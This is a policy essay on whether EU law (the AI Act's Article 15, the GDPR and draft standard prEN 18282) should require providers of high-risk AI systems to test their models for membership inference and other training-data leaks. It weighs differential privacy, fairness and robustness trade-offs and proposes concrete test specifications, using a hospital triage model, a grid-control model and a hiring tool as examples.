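Results for skin images vary just as much. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) used a newer method and lost less than 5% of accuracy at ε = 1. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review, lists an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 69% to about 43% at ε = 3. These results show that ε alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy a provider will lose. They don't show how much of the improvement came from better training, because the two studies used different methods and data.

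### Why rare groups lose most

Clipping and noise make it harder for a model to learn from rare cases than from common ones. Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and the noise typically shifts the total by about 5. If 1,000 chest pain patients all push the model in the same direction, they can shift the total by up to 1,000, so the noise hardly matters. The diver can shift it by at most 1, which is too little to distinguish from the noise. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves a version of this for simple networks: the error caused by privacy shrinks as a group's share of the data grows.

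*Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) summarises a 2019 study which found that differential privacy disproportionately reduces accuracy for under-represented groups. As a result, the unusual patients most at risk of exposure by attacks on an ordinary model are also the most likely to receive wrong predictions from a differentially private one.

A group's size can affect how much accuracy it loses more than whether it is disadvantaged. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) combined differential privacy with algorithms meant to improve fairness, and some of the largest losses of accuracy were in privileged groups. In one dataset, accuracy fell by up to 49% for an under-represented group with favourable outcomes.

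In the chest X-ray study, patients aged 70 or over usually had the worst results with privacy protection, but most of the gap between age groups existed without it. For models pretrained on other chest X-rays, privacy protection increased the difference in AUROC between the best and worst age groups only from 3.9 to 4.4 points. For models pretrained on everyday photographs, the gap narrowed slightly, from 6.6 to 6.2 points, because results got much worse for every age group. A regulator that looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that privacy protection had made those models fairer.

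Better training methods can reduce the harm to small groups. Some versions of DP-SGD adjust the clipping limit automatically, and the limit can fall so low that it removes most of what unusual records contribute. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) sets a minimum for the limit, which significantly improved accuracy for the worst-performing class. In the X-ray study, starting from relevant images gave the best results for the worst-off group in all five datasets.

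### Can a model be accurate, robust, private and fair at once?

Article 15 requires accuracy and protection against both adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, but these aims can conflict. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six ways of training models to resist adversarial examples, and all six made membership inference easier.

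*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (2022) reported that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a membership inference attack on CIFAR-100 models identified 34% of the training images for an ordinary model and 60% for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training makes the model fit many altered versions of each image as well as the original, so each image has more influence on the model. A provider that hardened a melanoma app against doctored photographs could therefore expose more of the patients in its training data.

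*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) examined how the extra leakage depends on the amount of training data and on how large a change to its input the model has to withstand. A provider whose model only needs to withstand small changes may not have to give up much privacy.

Privacy can also affect robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites two studies from 2021 in which aspects of private training made models more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and a later analysis showing that private models can be robust. The paper introduces a training method that lets developers choose how much robustness to trade for protection against model inversion. This is useful for a mammography system that only hospital staff can access, because doctored images may be a smaller risk there than leaked patient data.

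*Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* cites a 2019 proof that no useful model can be both differentially private and exactly fair, although approximate fairness is achievable. No provider could therefore meet a rule that required both a strict ε and identical error rates for every group. A regulator could instead set a minimum accuracy for each group and let providers look for the strongest privacy that meets it.

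Providers should run all these tests on the same finished model. If the triage provider measures accuracy in January, adds adversarial training in February to pass a security test and adds noise in March to reduce leakage, the January figures no longer describe the product. Patients with rare conditions are the most likely to be worse off, but they barely affect average accuracy.

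## Should tests for these attacks be mandatory?

A provider that wants to know what its model reveals about patients has to attack the model before anyone else does. EU law gives providers several reasons to run such tests but doesn't clearly require them.

### Attacks that leave the system unchanged

Article 15(5) first requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Someone who queries the triage model to learn whether a neighbour once took an overdose doesn't obviously alter any of these, because every ranking stays the same. But in the version that the European Commission publishes, the same paragraph also requires measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, including confidentiality attacks.

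A provider could resolve the mismatch in its own favour by arguing that a confidentiality attack matters only if it helps someone manipulate the system. For example, an attacker might copy the triage model and then search the copy for phrases that move a patient up the queue. On this narrow reading, the provider wouldn't have to guard against the curious neighbour.

A wider reading, which covers both attackers, has better support. Recital 76, which explains the requirement, also mentions attempts to compromise a system's "security properties", which security specialists take to include confidentiality, integrity and availability. Nolte and colleagues understand confidentiality attacks as attempts to extract information about the training data or the model. They note that recitals aren't strictly binding but have been highly authoritative in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The narrow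 reading would also make the item nearly redundant, since the list already names the attacks that manipulate a system.

Other parts of the Act support the same conclusion. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and asked four raters to identify the AI-specific risks behind them. The resulting list of 40 risks includes confidentiality attacks. The researchers call the list a minimum because Article 9 obliges providers to look for all known and foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as privacy. The raters were all AI engineers or researchers at the same institution, so the list has little authority as legal interpretation, but it makes it hard for a provider to claim that confidentiality attacks were unforeseeable.

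Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, to make sure the systems meet the Act's requirements. A provider that considers confidentiality attacks relevant should therefore test for them already. But the provider decides whether these attacks are relevant, which ones to try and how much leakage to accept.

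### What the draft standard adds

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, adopts the wider reading. It takes its definition of cybersecurity from Recital 76, including the words about security properties. Its definition of a confidentiality attack covers "extracting, inferring, or reconstructing sensitive information" related to training data or model parameters, so an attack doesn't have to change the system. A note gives membership inference as an example.

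The draft has clauses on measures against confidentiality attacks, confidentiality testing, when to repeat tests, how to document them and what counts as an acceptable result. The acceptance criteria for all types of attack share one page with several other clauses, so they probably don't include detailed pass levels for different uses.

The draft also lets a provider use alternative measures where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in its technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense for large language models, since few companies could train hundreds of copies of one for comparison. But a company could also use it to replace a strong attack with a weak one, and for most uses in Annex III, no outsider has to read the justification before the system is sold. The standard is also voluntary, so it would make confidentiality testing normal practice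 but not strictly compulsory.

CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft for enquiry on 7 May 2026, and the German comment period ended on 15 July. In June, the draft's catalogue entry gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date and classed the draft as not harmonised. If the standard appears on time, the European Commission will have nearly eleven months to assess and cite it before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The testing clauses might not improve much, because if the draft did well enough in the enquiry to skip the formal vote, the committee would leave the comments for the next version.

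### When does data protection law apply to a model?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to the processing of personal data whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Article 32 requires security measures that match the risk. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text for data protection officers, notes that this duty, like Article 15 of the AI Act, applies both when a company designs a system and when it uses the system to process personal data. Article 32 also mentions regularly testing whether the measures work, which comes close to a duty to test for leaks when a model contains patient data.

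It is hard to decide whether a model contains personal data, because it stores parameters rather than records. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, though it still applies to the training records that the provider keeps. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, about this question. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from the model itself or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

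According to the opinion, the likelihood must be "insignificant" for "any data subject", which is a demanding standard. In the medical models described earlier, membership inference did little better than guessing on average but identified a few patients with high confidence. A company that reported only the average would not have shown that its model was anonymous for those patients. But the EDPB gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant".

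The required evidence depends on who can access the model. The EDPB accepts that authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. It also distinguishes between protecting a model's output and protecting the model itself. For example, a filter that removes names from the output does not protect against someone who has a copy of the parameters.

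Fox Rothschild's *How anonymous is your AI model* (2024), a law firm's summary, says that companies should run sufficient tests covering widely known, state-of-the-art attacks. Webinar slides from the EDPB secretariat (2025) list membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and several forms of data extraction. These tests are not strictly compulsory, because the opinion lists possible evidence and treats no single item as conclusive. But a company that claimed anonymity without trying any attack would have a weak case.

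*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined IQVIA, a health data company, €7 million over data it had wrongly treated as anonymous. A provider that wrongly treats a model as anonymous might face a similar penalty.

The rules on anonymity are also changing. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for every recipient. According to Chatzitheodorou in *It's all 'relative'*, the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October 2026, takes a similar approach. The same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. If authorities applied this to models, the triage model could be anonymous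 for a software company with no patient records, but personal data for a rival hospital that can test its own patients' records against it.

The Digital Omnibus may bring further changes, since it also included proposals to amend the GDPR. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a page introducing an October 2026 essay by Professor Douwe Korff, still described what the package "would" change. A provider planning its tests for late 2027 therefore can't be certain how regulators will define anonymity by then.

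### The case for testing every high-risk system

A hospital would see no sign of a membership inference attack, so a test before the sale may be the only time anyone looks for the leak. A rule without exceptions would also apply to providers that misjudge their own data. For example, the maker of a grid-control model might believe it used no personal data, forgetting that the maintenance logs in the training set record which engineers were off sick. If the rule covered only systems trained on personal data, that company would exempt itself without checking.

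Testing is also getting easier. French authorities have released PANAME, a free tool that runs membership inference, attribute inference and data reconstruction attacks, with or without access to a model's internals. About thirty companies tried it before the release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME*. The tool standardises five steps, from connecting to the model to producing a report, so a small firm wouldn't have to design its own audit.

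Critics can reply that a mandatory test may create false confidence. A weak attack can confidently identify almost no training records where a stronger one identifies many. A provider that chose the weaker attack could truthfully report that it had found nothing. PANAME's developers stress that a test that finds no leaks doesn't rule them out.

This is a good argument against weak tests, but a mandate could guard against them by requiring providers to show that their attack works. The tester would deliberately train a leaky version of the model, for example by adding 50 records with the wrong priority and training for far too long. If the attack can't find those records in the leaky version, its failure to find patients in the real model is little evidence that the real model is safe. This check would expose tests that can't detect leaks, though it wouldn't protect against attacks that nobody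 has invented yet.

The time needed to train reference models depends on the system. If a small triage model takes ten seconds to train, a provider can train 256 of them in about 43 minutes. If fine-tuning a language model takes six hours, 256 versions would take 64 days on one machine. A universal rule would therefore need faster methods for large models, such as using fewer reference models or an estimate based only on the model's losses.

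Publishing the results could help attackers. Attackers who read that divers are easy to identify in the triage data would know where to look. A list of the most exposed patients would itself be sensitive health data. It would be safer to give hospitals a summary figure and show the details only to the authorities. Hospitals should receive some of this information anyway under Article 13.

A better objection to universal testing is that it would waste effort on systems whose training data isn't sensitive. A company that trains a lift's safety system only on door-sensor readings has no patient or customer records to protect. For such systems, a signed description of the training data, which an authority could check, would probably be enough. Having to write one would also make the grid company look through its maintenance logs.

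### Testing only where the risk is serious

A narrower rule would require tests only if the training data is sensitive and outsiders can query the model. Experts could then spend their time testing a public skin cancer app instead of a warehouse robot. Such a rule fits the words "where appropriate" in Article 15 and the EDPB's view that public and internal models may need different levels of testing. Teichmann also argues that controls such as cybersecurity should depend on each system's risk.

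Both conditions are harder to apply than they look. Data that seems harmless can reveal a great deal, such as pharmacy sales records that show who buys HIV medication. The word "outsiders" is also misleading, because a nurse with access to the triage model could look up a colleague. If the provider installs copies in 50 hospitals, a thief who breaks into any one of them can steal the model and query it as often as they like.

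The EDPB avoids part of this problem by saying that anonymity assessments should consider direct access to the model, even if the company has taken protective measures. Similarly, Chatzitheodorou points out that not giving a dataset to someone's relatives doesn't stop others from using the relatives' genetic information to identify that person. A tester therefore needs to consider what an attacker could learn elsewhere, as well as who has permission to use the model.

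The narrower rule would be more convincing if it applied more broadly, for example whenever revealing the training data might cause serious harm and anyone other than the provider's own staff can query the model or hold a copy. Nearly every medical product would then need a test, but a model that a company uses only internally might not. The company would still have to protect that model against theft and snooping under the GDPR if it contained personal data.

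### The case for leaving it to data protection law

Data protection authorities already investigate how companies handle personal data, and they can impose large fines. The GDPR also applies to models that the AI Act's high-risk rules would not cover, such as one that recommends products to a supermarket's customers. If market surveillance authorities enforced a separate test under the AI Act, a provider could pass one regulator's test and fail the other's, and it would have to pay for both.

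The main weakness is that the GDPR's effect on a model depends on whether the model is anonymous, and the provider is usually the first to judge this. A provider that decides its model is anonymous may see no reason to test it for leaks, although only a test could show whether the provider is right. The EDPB's opinion helps by telling authorities to expect a thorough evaluation. But an authority normally has to open an investigation to see that evaluation, and few patients would complain about a leak they can't detect.

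The GDPR also protects only personal data, so it does not cover a grid operator's records of weak substations. The AI Act's list of confidentiality attacks is not limited to personal data.

Data protection law therefore works better alongside the AI Act than in place of it. If product assessors and data protection authorities accepted the same test, a provider could run it once and use the result both for its AI Act documentation and as evidence that its model is anonymous. A product could still have an appropriate level of cybersecurity while its model contained some personal data. The provider would then have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, such as having a legal basis for processing the data.

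### The case for requiring proof instead

Attack tests can never show that a model doesn't leak. Differential privacy would replace them with a proven limit on leakage. A regulator could check the claimed ε and the training code without needing hundreds of reference models or an expert in the latest attacks. The EDPB says authorities should "crucially" assess whether a company used effective privacy-preserving techniques, and gives differential privacy as an example.

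Choosing ε is difficult. A loose value guarantees very little, while a strict one can make a medical model noticeably less accurate, especially for patients with rare conditions. A universal requirement could therefore force some providers to break Article 15's accuracy rule to meet its cybersecurity rule.

Providers would also still need to audit their software, because a programming error can invalidate the proof.

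Proof would work better as an option than as a requirement. A provider that trained its model with a strict ε could audit its software instead of running most attack tests. Other providers would have to test their models with attacks. This would reward companies for using the stronger protection without forcing them to use it where it would worsen patients' care.

### A triage model, a grid-control model and a hiring tool

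These positions lead to different results for three high-risk systems. The first is a small version of the triage model, trained on 5,000 patients and installed in several hospitals. The second helps control an electricity grid and contains no personal data. The third ranks job applicants, and its provider built it by fine-tuning another company's language model on 20,000 old CVs.

| Position | Triage model | Grid-control model | Hiring tool |
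|---|---|---|---|
| Test every system | Useful and cheap | Little to learn about people | Possible for the CVs, hard for the supplier's data |
| Test only serious risks | Required if hospital staff count as outsiders | Required only if grid secrets count as sensitive | Required if employers or applicants can query it |
| Data protection law only | Applies unless the model is anonymous | Doesn't apply | Applies, but two companies share the responsibility |
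| Require proof | Large loss of accuracy likely | Usually the wrong tool | Possible for the CVs only |

The triage model is the clearest case for a mandatory test. Its training data includes so few patients that each one can strongly affect the result, and their records are very sensitive. The small number of patients also means that differential privacy would noticeably reduce the model's accuracy. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would appear only five times in the data. With the clipping limit of 1 and noise of about 5 from the earlier example, the combined contribution of those five patients could barely match the noise. In a dataset of 300,000 patients, the same condition would appear 300 times and the model could learn it.

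But the small dataset also makes leakage harder to measure. If the provider has kept 1,000 patients out of training, the usual false positive rate of 0.1% allows only one false positive, so one unusual patient could change the result. Leakage is easier to measure at a rate of 1%, which allows ten false positives, but the result is less informative about the attack's most confident guesses. The provider can measure leakage better by training many models on random halves of the data, which is practical when each takes only seconds to train. This mainly tests the training method, so the provider should also attack the finished model.

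Testing for membership inference makes little sense for the grid-control model, because nobody is harmed if an attacker learns that a particular voltage reading was in the training data. The model could still reveal which substations run close to their limits, which would help a saboteur. CEN-CENELEC's draft covers such cases because it defines confidentiality attacks in terms of sensitive information, not only personal data. A useful test would try to work out the grid's weak points from the model. A rule requiring membership inference tests for every system would miss this risk, and the provider would still receive a certificate suggesting that the model was secure.

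The hiring tool needs two tests, and its provider can run only one of them properly. The provider can test for leaks of the CVs by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, which never trained on them. If the fine-tuned model assigns a CV a much higher probability than the original does, while the probabilities of 2,000 similar CVs that the provider held back have hardly changed, that is good evidence that the CV was in the fine-tuning data. The comparison saves the provider most of the cost of reference models, but it works only if the supplier lets the provider see the model's probabilities and not just its text.

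The provider can't do the same for the supplier's original training data, because it doesn't know what that data contains. If it prompts the model with a person's name and gets a plausible address, it can't tell whether the address came from the training data or was made up. Testing the fine-tuned model still matters, because fine-tuning can make a language model reproduce text that its developer had trained it not to output, but only the supplier can check that text against the original data.

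A mandate would therefore have to place part of the duty on the supplier, or at least require it to help. Article 25 of the AI Act already requires a written agreement under which component suppliers give the provider the information and technical access it needs, though many free and open-source components are exempt. The supplier could run an agreed test on its own data and pass on only the result, so neither company has to show the other its training data. A small hiring company may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, so a standard should specify the minimum.

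Data protection law gives the provider another reason to question its supplier. The EDPB says that a company deploying another developer's model that contains personal data should assess whether the developer trained it lawfully, and in more detail when the risks are higher. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, advise private organisations that collect personal data from the internet to take an inventory of it and filter out unnecessary categories. A supplier that followed this advice could answer the provider's questions more easily, though an inventory doesn't show what the model has memorised.

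The three examples support requiring tests under the broader conditions described above, with strict differential privacy as an alternative. This duty would cover the triage model and the hiring tool. The grid-control model would need a test only if its training data could reveal dangerous secrets, and that test would check for those secrets rather than personal data.

### What a usable mandate would have to specify

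The EU could introduce such a duty without amending the AI Act. The standards committee could add it to a later version of prEN 18282. Nolte and colleagues note that the Commission has to write guidelines on Article 15, and it could recommend the duty there. A rule that only required providers to "test for confidentiality attacks" would let them choose an easy test. The table shows what a more precise rule might require for the triage model, using illustrative numbers.

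| What to specify | Example for the triage model |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A relative who knows 20 facts about one visit, and a rival hospital with 2,000 similar records and a copy of the model |
| Records tested | All 5,000 patients, plus planted records that are easy to memorise |
| Metric | The share of members found at a 1% false positive rate, overall and for each patient |
| Pass level | A positive result may not multiply the odds of membership by more than 10 for any patient |
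| Tester | The provider runs a standard tool, and an independent body repeats some of the tests |
| Repeat schedule | After every retraining, and once a year with the latest attacks |

The threat model has the greatest effect on the other choices. The training text on AI and cybersecurity says that a threat model should cover the points where someone could attack the system, the likely attackers, and the probability and impact of an attack. A provider that could choose which attacker to test against might pick a weak one, such as a stranger with no patient records and only ten queries. A standard should therefore set a few fixed attackers for each type of product, including at least one with a copy of the model if hospitals receive copies. The draft standard has a clause on how much an attacker knows, but it is in the part on adversarial testing, not in the clause on confidentiality.

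The tested records must include the unusual patients, since a random sample of 100 out of 5,000 would probably miss the diver. Testing all 5,000 would include them, but if the test wrongly flags one safe patient in 100, about 50 will look exposed by chance. The provider can retest the flagged patients on a fresh set of models, where only one false alarm in 100 is likely to recur.

Setting a separate pass level for each patient reflects the EDPB's concern for "any data subject", but it requires many models. If 200 models are trained on random halves of the data, about 100 include a given patient and 100 don't. Suppose the attack flags the patient in 60 of the first 100 and 5 of the others. A flag then appears to raise the odds that the patient's record was used by a factor of 12, but after allowing for chance, the provider can be confident only of a factor of about 4.5. With 1,000 models,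 flagging the patient in 150 of the 500 trained with the record and 5 of the 500 trained without it would show that the factor exceeds 10. Training them takes less than three hours at ten seconds per model. Training that many language models would be too expensive, so the standard would have to accept a test on groups of records or on a sample of planted records.

No calculation can determine whether a factor of 10 is acceptable, and its effect depends on what the attacker already suspects. A model trained only on patients with HIV should have to meet a stricter limit than one trained on all emergency patients, because learning that someone was in the HIV model's training data reveals their diagnosis. Data protection authorities would be well placed to help set these limits, as they would also have to decide what counts as an "insignificant" likelihood.

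A provider that fails the test also needs to know what it may do next. Deleting the exposed patients' records could expose other patients and make the model worse at recognising rare emergencies. It might be better to reduce overfitting, return less information with each answer or stop giving hospitals copies of the model, and then repeat the test. An authority should be able to see the failed results too, or the provider could keep changing the random settings until the model passed by luck.

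Providers have an interest in a clean result, which is a reason to use an outside laboratory, but sending it 5,000 medical records creates a new privacy risk for the same patients. The laboratory could instead send its software to the provider, plant records that the provider can't recognise and take away only the results. A notified body could supervise this for medical devices. For systems that providers assess themselves, national authorities could repeat the test on a random selection each year, which would give every provider some reason to be honest.

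The provider should test the model before the sale and again whenever it trains the model on new records. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own patients' records should have to test its version too. Even an unchanged model needs new tests as attacks improve. If a better attack succeeds against a model that previously passed, the provider can replace it for future customers, but anyone who already has a copy can still use it to look for patients in the original training data.
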